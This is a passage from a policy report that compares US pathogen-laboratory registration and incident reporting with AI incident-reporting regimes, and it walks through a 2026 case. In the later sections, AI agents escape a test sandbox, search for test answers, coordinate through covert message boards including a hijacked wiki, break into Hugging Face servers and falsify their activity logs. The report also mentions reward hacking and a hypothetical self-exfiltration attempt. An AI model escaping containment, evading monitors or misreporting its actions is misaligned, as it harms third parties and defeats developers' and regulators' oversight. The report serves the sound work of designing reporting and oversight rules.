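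The list changes slowly, and officials review it every two years. APHIS proposed one set of changes in January 2024 (Federal Register, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, 2024). The final rule came out that December (Federal Register, 2024) and took effect on 16 January 2025. It removed five pathogens, including three species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that normally infects livestock and can cause a long fever in people. These three species had been the agents laboratories most often registered with CDC.

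### What a laboratory must file

The program uses a separate form for each kind of event. Some forms are applications, and the laboratory must wait for an answer. Others are only reports to officials about what has happened.

| Filing | When it is due | Must the laboratory wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (Form 1) | Before getting an agent, before most changes, and at least every three years | Yes |
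| Staff clearance | Before a person gets access, and every three years | Yes |
| Transfer (Form 2) | Before shipping or importing an agent | Yes |
| Theft, loss or release (Form 3) | Immediately, with the form within seven days | No |
| Agent found in a patient's or other diagnostic sample (Form 4) | Within seven days; immediately for the most dangerous agents | No, but it must normally destroy or transfer the agent within seven days, unless it is registered to keep it |

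On the registration form, the laboratory states which agents it will hold, who will have access to them, what work they will do and in which rooms. Officials may also ask for the laboratory's plans for security, biosafety and responding to accidents. They inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which covers one location, the named agents and the approved activities.

Each laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official with the authority to make sure it follows the rules. If this person leaves, the laboratory must tell the program immediately, and it can keep working with select agents only under a replacement officials have approved.

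Laboratories must also apply before they change anything covered by the certificate. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments that needed its review, about 70% of which added or modified a description of planned work. New applicants can wait years. One of the seven new laboratories the program approved in 2024 had applied in 2019, although such delays may partly reflect how long it takes to build and equip a secure laboratory.

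The FBI checks the records of everyone who needs access. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance. That year, the FBI found that the law barred 18 applicants, seven because they were in the country illegally and six because of a criminal conviction. Four appealed unsuccessfully.

### Experiments that need prior approval

A registered laboratory still needs separate permission for three kinds of experiment:

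- making an agent resistant to a drug when it is not known to become resistant naturally, if this could make the disease harder to control;
- making DNA that contains the genes for an extremely lethal toxin, a category that currently includes only botulinum toxin;
- combining the virus that causes COVID-19 with the genes that make the original SARS virus dangerous, or the reverse.

The laboratory also needs approval to keep the product of such an experiment. The program received only two requests in 2024, both to make versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them.

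The government has a separate policy for the risky pathogen research it funds and issued a new version in 2026. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) carried a report that even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would confuse researchers about which studies the government will fund. The three categories above are much narrower, so a researcher can usually tell in advance whether an experiment falls into one of them.

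### Reporting a theft, loss or release

A laboratory must contact CDC or APHIS by phone, fax or email as soon as it discovers a theft, loss or release. A theft or loss also goes to the police or another law enforcement agency, even if the laboratory has already recovered the material. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, the initial report must contain the following:

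| Theft or loss | Release |
|---|---|
| Name and strain of the agent | Name and strain of the agent |
| Estimated quantity | Estimated quantity |
| Estimated time of the event | Time and duration |
| Building and room | Building and room, and where the agent escaped to |
| Law enforcement agencies contacted | Number of people possibly exposed |
| | Response so far and remaining hazards |

A "release" includes any accident that exposes a worker, such as a needle-stick or a bite from an infected animal, even if nobody falls ill. It also includes any escape of the agent from the primary barriers, the equipment that normally contains it, even if the agent never leaves the building.

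The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, says a laboratory should send both the initial notice and Form 3 even if it does not know whether a theft, loss or release occurred. New York's RAISE Act, by comparison, requires a report only once an AI developer has at least a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

### What the annual figures show

At the end of 2024 the program covered 230 registered organisations, mostly universities and government laboratories. It carried out 196 inspections that year, some of them unannounced. Fierce Biotech's coverage of the 2007 Texas A&M case put the number of laboratories under CDC inspection at 350, so the program seems to have shrunk considerably. Cost may be one reason. The presidential order that created Tier 1, the group of agents most open to deliberate misuse, acknowledged that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage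 research, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules. However, the three organisations that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed to work with select agents.

A document from the Federal Select Agent Program (2022) gives the incident figures for 2020, which can be set beside those for 2024:

| Reports received | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 0 | 0 |
| Losses | 13 | 9 |
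| Releases | 158 | 273 |
| Releases that made a worker ill | 1 | 0 |

According to the Federal Select Agent Program, eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the other case. Reports of releases rose by 73% between the two years, but it is unclear from the totals alone whether laboratories had more accidents or became better at reporting them.

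Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 release reports, and registered laboratories submitted the other 83. Most of the unregistered laboratories test samples from patients or animals, and their staff often handle a sample on an open bench before they know what it contains. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 worked at unregistered laboratories. The program would have missed most of these exposures if it had required reports only from organisations that planned to work with select agents.

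The program suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024. It usually gives a laboratory 30 days to correct a violation, or longer under an agreed plan, and can refer serious cases to investigators who may seek fines. The program publishes its figures every year, and CDC (2017) released a series of reports to Congress on thefts, losses and releases going back to 2003.

### Texas A&M's unreported exposures

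In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella* while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria. That April, a clinic told the university that three other researchers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The rules required prompt reports to CDC, but the university did not promptly report either case.

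CDC inspectors visited in 2006 but did not learn of the infection. An employee was at home sick during the visit, and nobody at the university mentioned it, according to Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny*. Over three years, however, the inspectors had found poorly guarded agents and infected animals, and employees with unauthorised access.

The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, uncovered the cases. CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* reports that the group requested Texas A&M's accident records under the state's freedom-of-information law while reviewing laboratories that hoped to host a new national biodefence centre. The group published the *Brucella* case in April 2007 and the Q fever exposures in June.

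The university reported the *Brucella* infection about a year late, according to the Dallas Morning News (2007). A university official defended not reporting the Q fever exposures by saying that the university's health policy at the time did not require staff to report exposure alone. Campus Safety Magazine's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* adds that the official said the university had reported the exposures in April 2007, but CDC said it had never received the reports.

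On 30 June 2007 CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents. CDC investigators published their findings about two months later, and the agency kept the suspension in place until the university corrected its safety problems (CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*). AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) also traces the discovery to the Sunshine Project's public records requests.

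Texas A&M learned of the Q fever results in the month of the tests, but CDC heard nothing for at least a year. Better monitoring would not have helped with this delay, though it would have helped with Anthropic's visa applications, which the company itself was slow to notice.

Public records requests would also be less likely to expose an AI developer that hid an incident. Texas A&M is a public university, so outsiders could request its internal records. AI companies are private, and California exempts the incident reports they send to the state from its public records law. The public would have to rely on whistleblowers, outside researchers or audits such as those Illinois will require from 2028.

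### Gaps that officials and auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2017 that the program was not fully independent, because CDC and APHIS have their own laboratories that work with select agents. GAO also found that inspections might not focus on the riskiest activities, and that the program lacked a joint strategic plan. The program released one in November 2018, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*.

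Forgotten samples are another problem. Since 2003 officials have learned of at least 100 cases of select agents being found at places not registered to hold them. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a training company, lists typical causes, such as a scientist leaving without handing over the samples or a label using an obsolete name. In September 2026 CDC proposed a new form for reporting such discoveries immediately. Laboratories had been reporting them on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which made them difficult to track.

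Federal laboratory equipment can create a similar risk when agencies donate or sell it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, called for action on the biosecurity risks of disposing of this equipment.

CDC estimates that all the program's paperwork will take 8,919 hours a year. Even if registered organisations did all of it, they would average about 39 hours each. That is far less than the 333 hours per company implied by BIS's estimate for its AI reports, but CDC's estimate excludes the much larger cost of secure buildings and equipment.

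### What would carry over to training runs

Immediate incident reporting would be the easiest part of the program to copy. If a vial of anthrax disappears, the laboratory must report it at once, even if nobody is hurt. California and New York require developers to report stolen model weights only after a death or injury. A rule modelled on the pathogen program would require the developer to call or email as soon as it discovered the theft, and to send a fuller report within seven days.

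The definition of a release would also suit AI. A model that leaves its test environment has crossed a primary barrier, even if it does no damage outside. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to report the visa applications as soon as it discovered them.

An AI law could also require developers to have a Responsible Official. The pathogen rules require this person to have enough authority to enforce them. New York already asks large developers for contacts, but a contact person may have no say over a training run. With a Responsible Official, the government would know whom to call about a planned run or an accident.

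A hospital's diagnostic laboratory that finds plague in a sample must report it, even if it never planned to work with plague. AI laws mostly lack a similar duty. They could require a developer to notify officials when tests first show that a model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, regardless of its training compute. This would cover some of the distilled models that fall below every compute threshold.

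Registration before work begins, as required for pathogens, would only partly suit AI training runs. A form covering the company, site, staff, planned work and security arrangements would give officials much of what they would want to know about a planned run. There are far fewer frontier developers than pathogen laboratories, so officials could read every form. Requiring approval would be more difficult, because a laboratory may work with the same bacterium for decades, whereas AI developers can plan and finish a run within months and often adjust it along the way. If each change needed permission, as it does for pathogens, officials could delay a run on 100,000 chips over a new mixture of training data. A registration that took effect on filing would give officials the same information without the delay, but they could not use it to stop a run.

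### Where the comparison fails

Anthrax was known to be dangerous before any of today's laboratories applied to study it, but nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Training compute is only a rough guide. The quantity limits for toxins have a firmer basis than compute thresholds, because scientists can measure how much of a toxin kills an animal, and no similar measurement links training compute to deaths.

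Inspectors can also compare a laboratory's inventory with the vials in its freezer. At a data centre they could count the chips, but they would need records from the developer or the cloud provider to find out what the chips were computing. The finished weights are even harder to track. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Somebody could copy it to another country in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so requiring approval for each transfer would mainly restrain companies that intended to obey.

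Pathogens, like model weights, can be copied. A thief can take a tiny sample from a vial, leave the vial in place and grow more elsewhere, so a complete inventory does not prove that nobody has stolen anything. This may be one reason the program checks people as well as vials. AI developers could likewise check the employees who can access the weights, without checking everybody in the company.

The pace of change is a bigger obstacle. Reviewing the pathogen list every two years is adequate because new threats of this kind rarely appear. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will grow about 125-fold in the three years a registration certificate lasts. An AI regulator would have to revise its compute threshold far more often or rely more on tests of what models can do.

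Inspectors for the Federal Select Agent Program have detailed standards for locks, ventilation and record-keeping, and the program aims to issue each final inspection report within 30 business days. AI regulators could visit every frontier developer more easily than CDC and APHIS can visit 230 organisations, but they have no similarly settled standard for a safe training run. An inspector could confirm that a developer had reported the right number of chips and locked the server room without knowing whether the model would be dangerous.

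## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and who had to be told

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. No American AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone, whereas a laboratory that finds a pathogen outside its primary barrier must report it. The EU's rules probably required a report, but partly because of details of this incident that could be different next time.

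### The attack and the disclosures

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got online on 8 July and searched for the test answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

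The models ran as many separate agents, which used an improvised message board to share what they found. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an AI-driven intrusion of unknown origin |
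| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the European Commission, according to a Commission official |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before publishing *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its models' role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, while investigating a separate alarm on its own network. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after, so a stricter notification deadline would have saved very little time.

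### What the European Commission knew

On 31 July a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This contradicts, at least for the Commission, a complaint by Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. According to Yicai, he complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

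The Commission can't have had more than about a day's warning, though, because OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. Incident reports go to the AI Office rather than the Parliament, so Benifei may well have learned of it from the blog.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has published the notice or its exact date. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a formal serious-incident report or just warned officials informally. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, describes both companies' documents as voluntary disclosures that the AI Office found insufficient. If the EU's Code of Practice applied, OpenAI had five days from 20 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A notice sent before the blog post would have met that deadline comfortably.

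### Why a similar escape might not be reportable in the EU

Legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable depends mainly on what harm it caused and which model caused it.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) cites the scholars' article for the point that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack. Nobody died or was injured, and the attack did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which describes the attack well, but the guidance is not binding. If the models had reached the internet without breaking into anything, even the guidance might not have covered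 the incident.

Something close to that had already happened in the spring, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. They stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so the incident did not clearly trigger any of the Code's deadlines, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI eventually filed a report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

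The other difficulty is that the Act's duties generally apply to models on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol had been released when it took part in the attack, so the AI Office can argue that those duties applied. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply at all. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. But until a court or the Commission decides how far the research exclusion reaches, a developer whose unreleased model escapes can argue that it does not have to report the escape.

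### California's answer

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

This is plainly right for most of SB 53's categories. The agents did not take model weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. The deception category is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, not dishonesty. Cal OES may have thought the added risk of a catastrophe was too small. METR published its findings about two weeks after Snow spoke, and the spokesperson did not say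 in the statement whether Cal OES had reconsidered.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Newsom's veto of his earlier bill. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", he told Mission Local, because that bill had several ways to trigger state action. He also said that critics who had called the risks science fiction were wrong. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

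Wiener's claim is plausible but hard to test, because no agency ever had to interpret SB 1047. The bill would also have required outside audits, which might have uncovered the problem earlier. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the breach even though OpenAI did not have to report it.

### New York's answer

If New York's RAISE Act had been in force in July, its 72-hour deadline would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI had good evidence that its models were involved, to 23 July. But the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that New York and Illinois adopted from California. DFS might read the definition's deception category more broadly than Cal OES did, but OpenAI could not have known in July whether it would.

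The answer would probably have been different under the bill that New York's legislature originally passed. That bill covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, escaped or got out of control, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesperson for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include "events that haven't yet led to harm" (*California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*). OpenAI would have struggled to deny the increased risk, because it called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

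### The warnings before the breach

The better opportunity for a report came weeks before the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes a series of earlier events, several of them during training:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages on an internal software service | None recorded at the time |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet despite a ban | An internal team notices some of this activity |
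| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm during a test | Staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the internal service | They shut it down and block the known routes |
| 7 July | | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents get online by another route | OpenAI does not detect the resulting attack until 19–20 July |

If the law had required developers to report any model that got past the controls containing it, a report counted from 26 May would have been due on 29 May under a 72-hour deadline or on 10 June under a 15-day one. Both dates were at least four weeks before the models got out again on 8 July. Counted from 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July under the 72-hour deadline or on 20 July, after the attack was over, under the 15-day one.

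A report might not have prevented the breach, because officials might not have acted on it. OpenAI also writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board by early July. But a legal duty to report would have given the team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May a reason to tell those leaders.

The training may have made the problem worse. The agents that built a new message board in July had trained while the earlier one existed. Huxiu's legal commentary argues that OpenAI built the problem permanently into the model's weights by letting training continue after staff had noticed the strange messages. If so, officials needed to hear about the incident during the run.

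### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. It makes seven recommendations, and the Hugging Face case shows what most of them would change.

| Recommendation | Bearing on the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Could cover the escapes in May and the loss of control found on 5 July |
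| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Would remove the doubt about the unreleased model |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood Research investigated only because OpenAI let them |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until 20 July |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The agents had falsified some of the logs |
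| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Could make a company readier to report an escape nobody else has noticed |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed testing two days after shutting down the compromised service |

The first two belong together, because a near-miss rule limited to released models would have missed most of the warnings, and a training rule that required actual harm would have missed nearly all of them.

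The third addresses a weakness in what the public knows about the breach. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular behaviour in May. Much of the account of the May events rests on OpenAI's own report. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its own investigation had worked.

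Although OpenAI disclosed quickly in July, other cases suggest that companies may need a law to make them do so. When one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report. OpenAI later admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after a newspaper asked for comment.

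### Too many reports

OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way nobody intended, a common problem in training and evaluation. If every attempt to cheat on a test counted as a near miss, developers would send the AI Office's small evaluation unit more reports than it could handle. EU draft guidance on a different class of AI products sets a high bar for reporting breaches of fundamental rights, partly to prevent excessive reporting, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

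The definition of a near miss therefore has to be narrow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines one as an event that could have caused harm but did not, which in AI training could include almost anything. A more workable rule would require a report only when a model gets past a control, and would treat linked events as one. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents would then require only one report.

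The same study draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses both thresholds for mandatory reporting and channels for voluntary reporting. A law could require reports of successful escapes and invite reports of failed attempts. The pathogen program already handles hundreds of reports of small accidents a year.

### Legal exposure and leaks

Companies also worry, with some reason, that a report will be used against them. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information to the Commission and, as Stanciuc reports, may soon face formal investigations. However, staying silent would probably not have protected OpenAI, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces of the attack.

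By contrast, people outside the company often have no evidence of a near miss, so a lawyer could reasonably advise saying nothing. GovAI's proposed legal protection is therefore most valuable for near misses. It is also easiest to justify there, because no victim would lose a claim for compensation. Protection after a real attack would be much more controversial. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Benifei about renewed calls for EU liability rules, amid debate over who should pay for harm that models cause during testing.

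Leaks are a more practical problem. A report filed on 5 July might have described an unfixed flaw in software that other companies also used. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July. As with the BIS reports, a government file of such details would attract hackers, so the first notice should contain only the date, the model, the control that failed and a contact. The technical details could follow once the maker had fixed the flaw.

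Companies also fear for their reputations and trade secrets. The San Francisco Public Press reports in *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* that such fears helped narrow SB 53's protection for employees. Keeping near-miss reports confidential would ease those fears, but other developers could repeat the same mistake if officials never shared the lessons. GovAI's seventh recommendation would require sharing them, which officials could do without naming the company.

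None of this helps if the developer doesn't notice a problem. OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents on the German wiki for two months, until outside researchers found them.

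## One training run under every regime

Officials learned of the Hugging Face breach because something went wrong. A hypothetical training run in which nothing goes wrong shows how much they would learn from routine filings alone.

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in annual revenue approves a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 4 January 2027. The run uses the cluster of 100,000 H100 chips from the first section, at 40% utilisation, and starts on 1 March. It passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3 and 10^26 FLOP on day 29, and it ends on day 145 (23 July). Staff then use the model for two months before the company releases it in every market on 23 September.

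The company has trained frontier models before, employs researchers in New York and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It sends its summaries to the states at the end of each calendar quarter. The Chinese launch is the least realistic assumption, because the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in China, but it places the Chinese filing on the same timeline as the others.

### A calendar of filings

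The table gives the latest date for each filing. The notices to BIS come from a rule that the US government proposed in 2024 but never finalized, so they appear only for comparison.

| Date in 2027 | Stage of the run | Filing | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Not yet approved | New York: disclosure statement | The company's owners, offices and contacts |
| 15 January | Approved | Unfinished US rule: quarterly notice | The company plans a run above 10^26 FLOP |
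| 18 January | Approved | EU: notification | The estimate of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP and the method behind it |
| 19 February | Approved | Unfinished US rule: answers to questions BIS sent on 20 January | Security, control of the weights, any test results |
| 22 February | Approved | EU: Safety and Security Framework | How the company manages risk in general |
| 1 March | Training begins | None | – |
| 3 March | Passes 10^25 FLOP | None | – |
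| 29 March | Passes 10^26 FLOP | None | – |
| 31 March | Training | California and New York: internal-use summaries | Nothing about this model |
| 15 April, 15 July | Training | Unfinished US rule: quarterly notices | Changes since January |
| 30 June | Training | California and New York: internal-use summaries | Perhaps something about an early version, if staff use one |
| 23 July | Training ends, internal use begins | China: generative AI filing | Training data, test results and access to the model |
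| 23 September | Release | EU: Model Report and public summary of training data; California and New York: transparency reports | How the company trained and tested the model |
| 30 September | On the market | California and New York: internal-use summaries | Risks of internal use since July |
| Mid-October | On the market | China: algorithm filing | Basic facts about the algorithm |

The company does not have to file anything on the day training begins or on the days it crosses the two thresholds. It notifies the EU six weeks before training begins because it knows the expected total compute when it approves the run.

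On 29 March, the AI Office in Brussels knows the run's expected size and has the company's general safety plans. Cal OES and DFS have no document that mentions the run, and neither do Chinese officials. A European official therefore knows more about this American run than any American official, unless the company has volunteered the information. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have known more than the AI Office by then, including how the company protected the training process. BIS would also have asked for test results, but in February the company would have had results only for its older models.

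The AI Office learns little more during the run, although the company does. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for signatories to run quick tests at "trigger points", which a company may define by time, training compute or stage of development. Suppose the company tests the model after every 10^26 FLOP, or about once every 29 days. On 27 April, the second round shows that the model can find serious flaws in widely used software. The company must take this into account in its risk management, but the AI Office might not read about it until the Model Report arrives in September, almost five months later.

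The Chinese filing has the tightest schedule. Beijing officials reported that filings take two months on average. At that pace, the company would have to apply on the day training ends to launch on 23 September, and one failed test would delay the launch. The company could avoid this by launching later in China than elsewhere.

Illinois and the federal government might also learn about the model. Illinois would receive much the same registration and summaries as New York. The federal government could test the model if the company submitted it by 24 August for the voluntary 30-day review. The White House has kept its testing framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell what this review would cover.

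### What each regime would cover

The next table compares the filings with the eight things an official would want to know about a planned run. "Required" means the company must send or publish the information by the time of release, and "on request" means officials have the legal power to ask for it. The EU column assumes the company has signed the Code.

| Item | EU | California and New York | China | Unfinished US rule |
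|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Required; cluster on request | Required; owners in New York only; cluster absent | Required; cluster absent | Required, including the cluster |
| Compute | Required; chips and dates on request | Absent | Absent | Required only as "above 10^26"; details on request |
| Data | Required at release | Absent | Required before launch | On request |
| Method | Required at release | Absent | Required in part | On request |
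| Expected abilities | On request | Absent | Absent | On request |
| Planned tests | Required for the company as a whole | Required for the company as a whole | Absent; results required before launch | Results on request |
| Security | Required for the company as a whole | Required for the company as a whole | Required in part | On request |
| Conditions for stopping | Required in general terms | Absent | Absent | On request |

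The EU column is the fullest, but most of its entries depend on a voluntary code or on officials requesting the information. The Commission's power to request information about a model before its release is also open to dispute. The proposed US rule would have covered every item, but only if BIS had asked the right questions.

No current regime requires a description of the *planned* data. The EU's public summary must be "sufficiently detailed", according to the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, but the company publishes it with the finished model. China examines training data much more closely, but also after training. The timing matters because a company can remove a dangerous collection of virology papers from its data in February with almost no effort, but by September it might have to repeat part of the run to be sure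 that the model had not learned from them.

The gap in information about expected abilities is larger for the strongest models. The EU expects forecasts only from developers that contest the systemic-risk classification, and a company planning a run at 50 times the threshold would be unlikely to contest it. The risk forecasts in the company's framework can be date ranges and need not refer to this run. A bill introduced in the US House in June 2026 would address part of the problem by requiring frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

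The Code addresses stopping a run by requiring a company to describe the level of risk it considers acceptable. The company must also describe whether, and by what process, input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decision to continue development. A company could truthfully answer that no government has any influence, but the AI Office would at least know this before training began.

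The Commission can't close these gaps just by lengthening its notification form, because Article 52 requires only the information "necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met", which in practice means the compute estimate. To learn more, the Commission would have to send the company a separate request or get the law changed.

### Finding a run that nobody reported

If the company skips its January notification, it breaches the *EU AI Act*. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the AI Office can discover this through its own monitoring or through alerts from the panel of independent scientists. Under Article 90, the panel needs only a "reason to suspect" that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class to send an alert. A reasoned alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers.

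But scientists outside the company cannot test a model that is still in training. They would have to infer that the run was happening from chip orders, electricity contracts or satellite images of the site, and even then they could not tell whether the company was using the chips to train one large model or to answer customers' questions. The panel would probably notice the model only after its release.

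A register of computing clusters, which the 2024 US proposal would have given BIS, would help officials find unreported training runs. They could ask why a company with 100,000 chips had not reported any large runs. The EU, California and New York don't keep such a register. California and New York would have no reason to look for unreported runs anyway, since neither requires companies to report them.

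### Preparing defences

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that governments need lead time to respond to a dangerous ability. They could, for example, use the ability defensively or tighten export controls while the developer restricts access. In the invented case, the EU has 248 days between the notification and the release, which would be enough time to prepare for many threats.

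Officials would struggle to know which threat to prepare for. They cannot tell from a total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP whether to call the cyber agency or the health ministry. If they learned in April that the model could find software flaws, they could use it to search hospital and power-grid software first and repair the flaws it found. The voluntary US review would give them that information, but only a month before release. Chinese officials would have the model for about two months, but their standard tests do not cover cyberattacks or biological weapons.

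*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if AI systems take over much of AI research, dangerous abilities could improve so quickly that governments fail to recognise new threats in time. A quarterly summary would then be out of date by the time it arrived.

The office that receives a warning often can't act on it, and secrecy rules further delay passing it to one that can. The AI Office would have to consider what it could share with a national cyber agency, and Cal OES might doubt whether it could forward an internal-use summary at all.

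### Asking questions and demanding tests

The EU gives officials the strongest formal power to ask questions. After receiving the January notification, the AI Office could request a forecast of the model's abilities or the list of planned tests. If the company refused, arguing that the model was not yet on the market, the two sides would have to settle the dispute over the Act's research exclusion while the run continued. Because this company plans a commercial release, its case would be weaker than that of a company doing pure research.

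Cal OES can also ask, but it can't compel an answer. DFS at least has a named contact to ask. Chinese officials can withhold the filing number until they are satisfied.

The EU can also evaluate a model itself, and China tests every public chatbot before launch, but California and New York can do neither. Staffing limits this testing more than the law does. The AI Office's small evaluation unit has to monitor every systemic-risk model, and testing a model of this size for cyber and biological dangers takes specialists weeks. The notification arrives in January, eight months before the release, so the unit could start planning then. That may be the most practical benefit of early notice.

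Officials can also ask about the run afterwards. Signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so the AI Office could discover years later that the company had known about the software flaws since April.

### Ordering a pause

Suppose instead that the April tests show the model trying to copy itself out of the cluster. Under the laws described here, no state government could order the company to stop training. The EU could order the company to reduce a serious systemic risk, but its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model are mainly suited to models already on the market. China could refuse to allow a launch, but its filing requirements give officials no role in training.

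Two American proposals would fill this gap. A bipartisan bill introduced after the Hugging Face breach would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives more detail on how such a power should work. Senior officials named in the law could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

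A 72-hour pause would lengthen the invented run by about 2%. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated, the whole run would cost about $350 million, so the pause would waste about $7 million of computing. That is a modest price if the warning is real, but repeated false alarms would be expensive. The harder part is collecting enough evidence in three days to persuade a judge. Officials who already knew the planned tests and stopping conditions could show that the company had passed its own limit, but with only a FLOP figure they would have to start from the beginning.

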